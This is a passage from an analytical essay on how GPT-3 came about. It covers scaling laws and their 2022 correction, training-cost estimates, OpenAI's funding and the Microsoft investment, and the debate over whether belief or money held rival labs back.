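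The correction doesn't weaken Gwern's case for scaling and may strengthen it. If few-shot learning improved as much as it did while the loss fell by only a fifth or a quarter, a given reduction in loss brought more improvement than he thought. His extrapolation to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute gives a loss of 1.24, a fall of 28 per cent. He presents this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but in consistent units it is slightly larger.

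### Abilities were not on the graph

The law predicted a model's loss, but hardly anyone wants a lower loss for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this with economic growth, where the smooth total can't be used to predict which technologies will appear. Brown and colleagues hypothesized that few-shot learning would grow with scale, on the grounds that this was "plausible".

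*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models against their losses. On most types of task, scores improve fairly steadily as the loss falls, so a forecaster with the smaller models' scores could have made a decent guess at the largest model's. But scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stay flat at first and then climb quickly, so a line through the early points would have predicted almost none of the climb. Gwern says he knows of nobody who predicted, quantitatively, that these abilities would appear when they did.

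OpenAI was betting both that GPT-3 would predict text better than any earlier model and that it would be able to do new things. The forecast was good evidence for the first claim, but OpenAI had much weaker evidence for the second.

### Did the law come before the decision?

Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, but they say in a footnote that they had already finished the work when another scaling paper appeared in September 2019. The footnote is partly a claim to priority, so they had a reason to put the date early. If their account is right, OpenAI had its scaling law at least eight months before it announced GPT-3.

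The scaling law also shaped GPT-3's design, which came later. Brown and colleagues explain that they relied on the scaling analysis when they chose to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual.

Neither the scaling-law paper nor the GPT-3 paper dates OpenAI's decision to scale up, so the decision may have come before or after the scaling law. OpenAI already had reasons to go bigger in February 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports steady gains across tasks over four model sizes, and notes that even the largest model still underfit its training text. Microsoft's billion-dollar investment came in July 2019, before the law was public and perhaps before it was finished. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper are also among the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper. Most likely, one group of people already wanted to train a much larger model, measured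 the trend while preparing to do it, and used the results to choose the size.

### Was the law itself the new idea?

The scaling laws were only partly a new idea. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published straight lines on logarithmic axes in 2017, and they cite a 2016 speech-recognition paper that had already found a power law in the amount of training data. That paper's first author was Dario Amodei, whom Kaplan and colleagues credit with guiding their project at OpenAI.

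Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues point out in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) that the Baidu work offered no way to predict how a particular model would perform. Their paper, the September 2019 one mentioned in OpenAI's footnote, predicts error from both model size and data size. Kaplan and colleagues say its predictions are similar to their own. So a second group, working independently, had reached much the same kind of law by the same autumn.

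OpenAI's main additions were the compute law and the advice to use most of a larger compute budget for a larger model. This advice broke clearly with Baidu's results. In Hestness and colleagues' word models, the best size grew roughly as the data to the power 0.69, so doubling the model size called for about 2.7 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that 1.7 times as much would be enough to prevent overfitting. A very large model would need an enormous corpus to justify it on Baidu's figures, but on OpenAI's it looked worth building with text that a laboratory could collect.

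Still, it's hard to call the forecast the scarce input. The largest model behind OpenAI's law was no bigger than GPT-2, and Google could have run the same experiments. Sharan Narang, the second author of the Baidu paper, had the right background, and by October 2019 he was a co-author of T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model. A rival that waited for OpenAI to publish in January 2020 had only four months to plan and complete such a run before GPT-3 appeared. The law may therefore explain some of OpenAI's head start, but not why nobody else looked for such a law.

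Reading the forecast wasn't enough to convince people, either: Gwern knew the scaling papers and still had his doubts before GPT-3.

### The 2022 correction

The advice to favour size over data turned out to be wrong. An early sign came from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, plots loss against model size on several kinds of text. The smaller models, up to 7.1 billion parameters, lie close to a straight line, but Gopher is well off it on many datasets. The paper's two possible explanations are that Gopher had trained on too little text or that the power law was breaking down.

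Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave strong support to the first explanation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute to find which size had the lowest loss. They concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

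To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other large models on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

The usual summary of the result is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7. To rebalance GPT-3, keep its compute fixed and set the tokens to 20 times the parameters:

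6 × N × 20N = 3.14 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion parameters, with about 1 trillion tokens

Here is the same compute divided three ways. The range in the first row depends on how one adjusts Kaplan and colleagues' rule for batch size.

| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | about 300 to 500 billion | about 100 to 170 billion | 0.2 to 0.5 |
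| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more data than its own 2020 scaling law recommended. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which relies on that law, calls 300 billion tokens "inefficiently much data" for the series. OpenAI was right to exceed the recommended amount, but it should have used far more.

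### Why the two laws disagree

One likely cause is that Kaplan and colleagues judged short training runs by the early part of long ones. Their standard run lasted 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fell gradually to zero. A model usually reaches its lowest loss only once the learning rate has come down, so a short run looks worse when judged partway through a long schedule than it would with a schedule of its own. This affects the smallest budgets most and makes smaller models with longer training look best there, so the best size appears to grow too quickly as the budget rises. They came close to spotting the problem, as they list among their caveats that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early.

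They also left the embedding table out of their parameter counts, which probably contributed. One of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters by their count, but its embedding table adds another 6.4 million. For a model of GPT-2's size, the table adds only about 5 per cent. Leaving it out therefore understates the size of small models far more than large ones, and this exaggerates how fast size should grow with compute.

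Hoffmann and colleagues' figures are not exact either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructs part of their data and disputes the confidence intervals on one of their fits. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model many times may prefer a smaller one trained on more data, because it is cheaper to run.

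### A good bet with a bad recipe

GPT-3 succeeded even though, by Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, it was more than three times too large for its compute. One reason is that a moderate error in model size adds little to the compute needed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. By the Hoffmann estimate, GPT-3 was outside that range, so it probably needed more than 20 per cent extra, but a model of the wrong size still improves as its compute grows.

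OpenAI was right that more compute would keep lowering the loss but wrong about how to allocate that compute, and only the first judgement mattered. A rival could have done the same thing without a better theory. This supports the popular account that commitment mattered more than insight, and counts against the idea that OpenAI won because it understood scaling better than anyone else.

However, a laboratory that had found the right balance between model size and training text in 2019 could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so a better idea could have replaced some of the money. Its model would also have been about 3.4 times cheaper to run per token, but would have needed more training text. OpenAI's five sources contained about 500 billion tokens, so a trillion-token run would have had to use each token twice on average or include more of the web pages that OpenAI's filter rejected.

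Nobody took that route at the time. Hoffmann and colleagues found that large language models in general were undertrained, because developers had kept enlarging them without adding data. The laboratories that followed OpenAI in building large models had copied this mistake. The models that Chinchilla beat included Gopher, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion).

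## What the bet cost and where the money came from

The usual estimate of GPT-3's cost, about $5 million, is reasonable for the one training run that produced the released model, but it excludes the staff, the experiments and the machine it ran on. OpenAI could probably have paid for the run out of donations, but not for the machine.

### The price of one run

The best-known estimate comes from Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview he wrote soon after the model came out. The calculation starts from GPT-3's training compute, about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and converts it into time and then into money:

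time = 3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (28 × 10¹² FLOP a second) ≈ 3.1 million processor-hours

cost = 3.1 million hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million

Li used OpenAI's slightly lower compute figure and rounded down, which is why most people quote $4.6 million. Training GPT-3 on a single Nvidia V100 would have taken 355 years.

The compute figure is reliable, but the speed and the price are Li's assumptions. His price of $1.50 an hour for a V100 was the rate charged by Lambda, the processor rental company on whose website he published the overview. For the speed, he took the chip's theoretical 14 teraflop/s with 32-bit numbers and doubled it because large models can use shorter 16-bit numbers. The V100 also has special units for multiplying matrices, with a theoretical speed of 112 teraflop/s, but he didn't expect a real training run to benefit fully from them.

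The table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li's: 28 teraflop/s, $1.50 an hour | 3.1 million | $4.7 million |
| 14 teraflop/s | 6.3 million | $9.4 million |
| 56 teraflop/s (half the special units' top speed) | 1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 112 teraflop/s (their full top speed) | 0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 28 teraflop/s, at one-sixth of the price | 3.1 million | $0.8 million |

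Li's guess at the speed was close. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, the 2021 study that compared GPT-3 with Google's models, reports that the actual run used 10,000 V100s for about 15 days, at 24.6 teraflop/s per processor. At $1.50 an hour per processor, that raises the estimated cost to $5.3 million.

The price is the weaker assumption. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and the two companies haven't published what OpenAI paid for it, if it paid anything. The table includes the last row because OpenAI had once bought computing from Microsoft at about a sixth of the normal price. Owning hardware also costs a different amount from renting it. In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones estimated the cost using a purchase price of $10,000 per V100, written off over a year. That gives about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, or $3.6 million for GPT-3's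 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Jones also noted that cheap gaming cards could in theory bring the rate down to $25, or about $90,000 for GPT-3, but he doubted that anyone could run them that efficiently.

The $5 million figure is roughly what an outsider would have paid at market rates, if anyone had been renting out thousands of V100s with fast enough connections between them. It is a good guide to the size of the bill, but we can infer little from it about how much cash OpenAI spent.

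### GPT-2 was cheap

The only compute figures for GPT-2 are the outside estimates, which differ by a factor of nearly thirty. Using Li's figures for speed and price, the compute cost ranges from about $3,700 to about $104,000.

A separate estimate comes from Andrej Karpathy, who said from memory years later that the run took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At the $8 an hour he quotes for each chip, that comes to about $43,000, well within the range.

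Even the highest of these figures is less than the yearly cost of one experienced machine-learning researcher. Money therefore can't explain why OpenAI trained GPT-2 and other companies' labs didn't. A good university group could have paid for the final run. Money could only have been the scarce input for GPT-3.

### From the run to the programme

Staff probably cost more than computing. Jones made a sensible guess of $10 million for labour, on top of about $5 million for compute, based on the length of the GPT-3 paper's author list and the size of OpenAI. Spread over 31 authors, $10 million is about $320,000 each, or roughly a year of each person's time at San Francisco salaries. Some of them surely spent less than a year on GPT-3, but people who weren't authors also worked on it.

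The experiments are harder to price. The seven smaller GPT-3 models have about 25 billion parameters in total, and OpenAI trained each one on the same 300 billion tokens. By the six-times rule, they add 14 per cent to the compute, or about $0.7 million at Li's rates. OpenAI trained the largest model only once, so it didn't pay for a second full-sized run, but it hasn't published a figure for failed runs, software tests or the work on scaling laws.

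The machine was a much larger expense. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics processors, the same number that the carbon study gives for GPT-3's run. At Jones's figure of $10,000 each, the processors alone would cost $100 million, before the network, the building and the electricity. GPT-3 needed the machine for only about two weeks, so it accounts for only part of that cost. But someone had to commit the $100 million before the run could happen, and then find other uses for the machine.

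Microsoft also gave up computing power that its own staff wanted. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. GeekWire reports that he called the investment a "one-way door", because scarce machines would go to OpenAI instead of Microsoft's own AI teams.

### Who is telling the story

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's early finances came out through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI responded by publishing emails it had selected. Musk's lawyers filed a large set of exhibits before the trial. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents in the case, warns that the latest batch is a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

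The trial also did not settle which account is right. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had brought them too late, and, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), it never reached the allegations. Emails from the time are better evidence than testimony given years later by people with billions of dollars at stake, but each side had good reason to leave out emails that hurt its case.

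### A charity with a billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with an announced $1 billion in commitments. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless". OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million.

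Cloud companies added to this with discounts. From 2016, according to Sherwood News, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 million for $60 million worth of computing. Altman told Musk at the time that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation", which matches the difference. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Nadella later described the arrangement in court as a loss leader from which Microsoft hoped to get some marketing.

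OpenAI's leaders did not always think they needed enormous machines. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk by email that AI was held up by a lack of key ideas, and that massive clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". But by June 2017 he wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Both emails are in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a collection OpenAI published in December 2024.

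Sutskever attributed his change of mind to new software that let hundreds of processors work on one experiment. Before that, a rich laboratory could run more experiments than a poor one, but not much larger ones, so a university could still compete. Afterwards, he wrote, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive was 10 to 100 times larger.

OpenAI now says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, but the emails it published show that it was asking for less than $20 million at the time. A plan that Sutskever sent in July 2017 called for expanding the cluster from 600 processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5 to $6 million for a year's running costs. Under the plan, spending would have to rise exponentially each year, but OpenAI could probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable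 as a person across the board) with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. That implies spending billions a year at some stage.

Sutskever's estimates of how many processors competitors had help explain the urgency. He thought Google Brain had around 100,000 and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. If he was right, Google Brain had more than 150 times as many as OpenAI.

None of this money was for language models. OpenAI's big project was a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and its leaders thought this kind of self-play was the way to AGI. As late as January 2018, Brockman described self-play to Musk as the "credible path". OpenAI had therefore decided that it needed far more computing power well before it decided to use it for language models. This makes the GPT-3 bet look more like a better use of an existing policy than a sudden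 insight about language.

### The argument over a company

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders, including Musk, were discussing a for-profit company, but the talks broke down over who would control it. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership and the job of chief executive. This is consistent with an email that September in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman wrote back that the structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until its leaders committed to staying with the nonprofit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file.

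Musk testified that he never objected to a for-profit arm as long as it stayed small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports him saying that there would be a limit on profits and that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". Altman testified that the founders thought no one person should control AGI. The accounts differ mainly about motives, and both men accepted at the time that donations might not be enough.

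Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries while Musk withheld his money. Among other options, OpenAI then considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but Musk replied that this would destroy its credibility. He preferred a merger with Tesla, which OpenAI says would have immediately brought a billion-dollar budget, but OpenAI's staff didn't want to work for Tesla.

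Brockman's email to Musk of 31 January 2018 is the best evidence on why OpenAI's legal form mattered. He reported that some of the reputable people he and Sutskever had approached believed AGI could arrive within ten years. Among them he had found an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". So people with the same opinion of OpenAI's prospects would put up more money if they could get a return on it, but a nonprofit can't sell shares. In the same email, Brockman still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because he saw the moral high ground as its biggest tool.

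Musk left the board the next month.

### "Billions per year immediately or forget it"

On 17 December 2018, two months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, Altman sent Musk an update. Most of it was about Dota and a robot hand. In a short paragraph on language, Altman hoped that OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the next year. He also mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and said that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth".

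Musk replied nine days later that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough either. He said OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that without a dramatic change it had zero chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind.

GPT-3 came out 17 months after that email. By then OpenAI had secured a single commitment of $1 billion, not billions a year, and the final training run cost about half a per cent of that sum at market prices. Musk overestimated how much money it would take to be relevant in 2020, though he was closer to right about the years that followed.

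Altman's remark is more interesting, because the two years from December 2018 cover all of GPT-3's development. If he meant it, OpenAI could have paid a $15 million bill for compute and labour with money it already had. But he was writing to a former donor who doubted him, so he had a reason to sound comfortable, and the growth he had in mind may not have included a machine with 10,000 processors.

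In March 2019 OpenAI announced the new structure, a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP that the nonprofit would control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was fairly loose. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an internal email that it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies.

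### Why Microsoft said no, then yes

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down before. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia processors for the Dota project, and Altman followed with a formal request in August. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, liked the publicity but told Nadella that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI instead rented the processors from Google, the company it most feared.

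The emails from January 2018 are harsher. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of a breakthrough. According to PC Gamer, Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or partners, but he saw no benefit to Microsoft from discounting hardware for it. The Xbox division was interested in using OpenAI's methods in games but would not cover the $35 to $50 million of extra credits.

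Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Scott explained why he had changed his mind in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024). He wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over games. The laboratories had reused their gaming infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". He became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as a very good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

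Scott's email is valuable because he wrote it to persuade his colleagues, long before any lawsuit. Fear of Google is at least as prominent in it as faith in OpenAI. He praises the laboratories for their data centres, chips and software, not for any theory about scale. Nadella gave a tidier reason in his deposition, that he and Scott judged transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. That may well be true, but he said it after those models had made Microsoft a great deal of money.

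David Luan told Latent Space that he flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer to make the company's last pitch to Nadella, Scott and Hood before the investment. His job was to present the research plan and then show them GPT-2. The team had finished a slightly larger version only a day or two earlier, and a new version of a model can behave quite differently from the last. Luan had prepared examples that worked, but he was up all night worrying because he knew he would have to let Nadella and Scott type in whatever they liked.

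He doesn't say what they typed or how they reacted. The demonstration evidently didn't deter Microsoft, and Scott's email shows that he was thinking about language models that June, but this isn't enough to conclude that one meeting won the investment. Gates, for one, still wanted Microsoft to build its own models.

Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when other potential investors had passed, as Quartz (2026) paraphrased him. He was a witness for a defendant whose lawyers wanted to show how much risk it had taken, and two pieces of evidence suggest that he exaggerated. In January 2018, Brockman had reported plenty of interest from investors. The partnership agreement also weighted investors by how much they had contributed, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 per cent of the total. If the whole billion counted, other investors had put in about $180 million.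 That is more than OpenAI had ever raised in donations and would have paid for GPT-3's processors, though no one else is known to have offered a billion.

### How much of the billion was money?

On 24 July 2019, Fortune described the deal as a $1 billion cash investment, some of which might return to Microsoft as payments for its cloud service, Azure. But Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes later reported in The Information's *Free Rent* that they had seen internal data showing OpenAI had produced hardly any revenue for Azure, because the deal included "a lot of Azure credits" and OpenAI could train its models practically for free.

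Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the split between cash and credits. The split matters more for the size of Microsoft's bet than for OpenAI, which would have spent much of the cash on computing anyway. Providing the machines costs a cloud company less than the list price of the credits, and almost nothing if the machines would otherwise sit idle. Microsoft therefore probably risked less than $1 billion.

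Besides a stake in the profits, Microsoft received exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Brockman told Fortune that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" share. But major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block any of them. Hood expected most of Microsoft's gains to come from Azure sales rather than from the capped return.

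### An hour of Google's budget

Jones estimated in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital equipment. A company that spends $40 billion a year spends about $4.6 million an hour.

| Item | Cost | Time for one of these companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's final run, highest estimate | $0.1 million | under 2 minutes |
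| GPT-3's final run | $4.7 million | 1 hour |
| GPT-3's compute and labour, by Jones's guess | $15 million | 3 hours |
| 10,000 V100 processors | $100 million | 22 hours |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | 9 days |

Jones's figures are very rough, and most of this spending was already committed to warehouses, data centres and existing products, so a manager at Amazon could not have just taken an hour's worth of it. But GPT-3's final run would look expensive to any of the three companies only if the estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Microsoft also held more than $100 billion in cash when it made its investment, according to Fortune (2019). Jones used the spending comparison to argue that companies could immediately afford far larger models.

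As a charity, OpenAI had received perhaps $130 million, made up of Musk's contribution and over $90 million from other donors. GPT-3's final run would have cost less than 5 per cent of that, but buying the 10,000 processors would have taken about three-quarters. So OpenAI could have afforded GPT-3 as a nonprofit only if someone else had owned the machine and rented it out for two weeks.

OpenAI might have struggled to find a company to supply this much computing if it had remained a nonprofit. Microsoft and Google had both rented computing to OpenAI before it changed its structure, and Microsoft had done so at a loss. But when OpenAI asked for much more in 2017 and 2018, Microsoft's executives kept asking what they would get in return, and a charity had little to offer them except publicity. The new company could offer a share of the profits as well as a licence. It's hard to be certain that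 the legal form made the difference, because OpenAI's main project also changed from Dota to language in the same period, and Scott cites the language models in his email as a reason for taking OpenAI seriously. Brockman's comparison of donors with investors is still good evidence that the form mattered, because it concerns the same people before OpenAI had a language model to show them.

The change caused other problems. In March 2018, after hearing about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm, Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. Six years later, Musk sued, largely over OpenAI's turn from charity to business.

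OpenAI's rivals had none of these difficulties. OpenAI went first even though it was short of money and they had plenty. This is the opposite of what the popular explanation would lead us to expect, if "willing to pay" means having the funds. OpenAI had to create a new kind of company and win over Microsoft to get its processors. Google, where Noam Shazeer wanted a trillion-parameter model, had already bought its own.

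## The argument that belief was the missing input

GPT-3's final training run would have cost Google or Microsoft about an hour's spending, so a shortage of money can't explain why neither built such a model first. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern gives the best-known alternative explanation, that they could have done it but didn't believe it would work.

### The argument in steps

Gwern kept adding to the essay throughout 2020, and the dates matter because he was partly describing events as they happened. He wrote about GPT-3's results within weeks of the announcement. In the part about rivals he counts a quarter of a year since then, so it dates from about August, and he updated it on 26 October. The argument goes like this:

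1. Larger models keep improving. GPT-3 was well past the size at which Gwern had expected the gains to fade, and the curve had not bent.
2. Going further is cheap by the standards of large science. He thought models with trillions of parameters would need budgets of perhaps $10 to $100 million.
3. Google Brain and DeepMind have the hardware, the budgets and the people.
4. Neither has built anything comparable. By late October, no dense model except GPT-3 had more than the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.
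5. So what they lack is belief. Gwern calls it "the courage of their convictions" and thinks no amount of money or hardware can make up for it.

The second step is easy to accept. By Gwern's figures, the Manhattan Project and the ITER fusion experiment each cost roughly 5,000 times as much as GPT-3's final training run. IBM reputedly spent more than $5 million in 1997 on the last version of Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess.

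The problem lies between the fourth step and the fifth, where Gwern rules out money, hardware and staff and concludes that belief must be what is left. That works only if his list of possible explanations is complete, and the list omits who inside a company controls the machines. He also says little about tacit knowledge, although he warns readers never to underestimate the tweaking and "special sauce" that copying GPT-3 would take.

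His direct evidence of disbelief is weaker. He cites the disdain for scaling on machine-learning Twitter and the criticism of each OpenAI release, but the researchers who complain on Twitter rarely allocate a company's processors.

Five months was also a short time for a rival to appear. A laboratory that came to believe in scaling on the day OpenAI published GPT-3 would still have had to find the machines, write the software and finish a long training run by October, and it might not have announced the result. Gwern's observation was correct, but outsiders could not have distinguished a laboratory that still rejected scaling from one that believed in it but had not yet announced a model.

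### Sutskever's third ingredient

Gwern introduces his discussion of rivals by quoting Ilya Sutskever, who says the ideas already existed but data and compute were missing. Sutskever says conviction that the mixture would work was also needed.

Sutskever's remark was about the years around 2012, although in an essay on GPT-3 it reads like an explanation of GPT-3. It comes from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview recorded before the coronavirus pandemic and therefore before GPT-3 came out. Fridman had asked what made deep learning succeed over the previous ten years, and Sutskever's answer was about the period when he helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to take neural networks seriously. The missing data he meant was "supervised", meaning that people had labelled it, and GPT-3 did not need such labels.

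Earlier in the interview, Sutskever describes how AlexNet came about, and by his account he was convinced before the code he needed existed. He became convinced in about 2010, after another researcher, James Martens, trained a ten-layer network from scratch. His main remaining doubt was whether there would be enough compute for a convincing result. Then Alex Krizhevsky wrote extremely fast code for training such networks on graphics processors, and they went ahead.

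When Fridman remarks that people hadn't believed for a couple of decades, Sutskever defends the doubters. He says neural networks "really did not work on anything" at the time, and it was "pretty rational" to conclude that they weren't making progress. In his view, hard tests ended the argument because nobody could dismiss a good score on them.

This makes the remark weaker support for Gwern than it first appears. Conviction matters most when the evidence is poor, as it was in 2010. By 2019 a rival could look at seven years of successful deep learning, Baidu's curves and GPT-2, so it needed much less faith to try the next step. Sutskever's conviction about scale has also varied. In 2016 he told Musk that a lack of ideas was holding AI back, and in November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field was moving "from the age of scaling to the age of research".

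### The hardware overhang

If the methods and the machines both exist but nobody combines them, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power could be bought for a method than anyone yet uses for it. Gwern credits the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them. Their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations, and AI researchers would have to wait until the same power cost about $1,000.

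AlexNet fits the argument that belief was the missing input, since Krizhevsky trained it on two gaming cards with a list price of about $500 each. Gwern also looked in 2020 for deep-learning research that used Summit, a US government supercomputer. Apart from one paper on classifying video, he found only materials science and biology.

In August 2020 Gwern put the relationship between money and belief into a rough formula in an online discussion. For someone to attempt scaling research,

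resources × fanaticism > a constant

As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more of it, so people need less fanaticism to try. This explains why a graduate student could start the deep-learning boom in 2012 when the owners of supercomputers had not.

But the formula works badly for Google, the case that matters here. Sutskever guessed in 2017 that Google Brain had more than 150 times as many processors as OpenAI, so it should have needed less than 1/150 as much fanaticism. Google also had Noam Shazeer, a determined believer in scale. Either almost nobody else at Google believed in scale at all, or "resources" has to mean the machines a believer can get, in which case the formula is no longer only about belief.

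Andy Jones, whose estimates of GPT-3's cost appear above, asked in July 2020 whether all of AI was in an overhang. He worried that companies could already build systems far more powerful than any that existed, and that GPT-3 would make them notice. He wrote that spending $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger was "entirely plausible right now". For comparison, Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from the market. In his view, executives only had to stop treating language processing as research with no immediate application and start asking how soon it would make a profit. He expected projects of that size at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

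Jones and Gwern agreed about the money and the machines, but Jones thought the demonstration would convert the rivals quickly, and Gwern thought it wouldn't.

### Willingness to spend as a number

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a less dramatic approach. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she announced a forecast of when AI might transform the world, most of which she had written before July. The report runs to more than 200 pages, according to Epoch AI, but its central comparison is simple. On one side is the compute that training such a system might take, with guesses based on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain. On the other is what a developer could bring to bear in a given year:

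effective compute = dollars it will spend × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

All three factors grow over time. The forecast date is the year in which their product reaches the requirement.

The first factor, which Cotra calls willingness to spend, combines belief with wealth. A rich company with little hope of success may spend as much as a poor one with high hopes, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. Combining belief and wealth is reasonable for predicting a date, but it doesn't show which of them was unusual in 2020.

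Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast, and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with later events. Both were close on willingness to spend. Their main error was on algorithms, which they predicted would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The later estimate is 3 times. Overall, they predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the error on algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on that part.

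Her model predicted that the industry's spending would climb steadily, and it was rather accurate on this point. That fits poorly with Gwern's view, because the prediction should have failed if rivals had been as unresponsive to evidence as he thought.

### One jump's worth of evidence

The sceptics doubted that GPT-3 had shown what its admirers said it had. The most careful of them is a pseudonymous blogger known as nostalgebraist, or nost for short. In July 2021 nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four claims:

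1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss might keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become more intelligent quickly enough, as the loss falls, for any of this to matter soon.

The blogger accepted the first three claims and rejected the fourth. Even if a language model would eventually become as capable as a person, that might take 10 times GPT-3's compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times, and the first three claims don't settle which. The enthusiasts expected the smaller number because GPT-3 was so much cleverer than GPT-2. Their whole timetable therefore depended on that one jump, and on having measured it properly.

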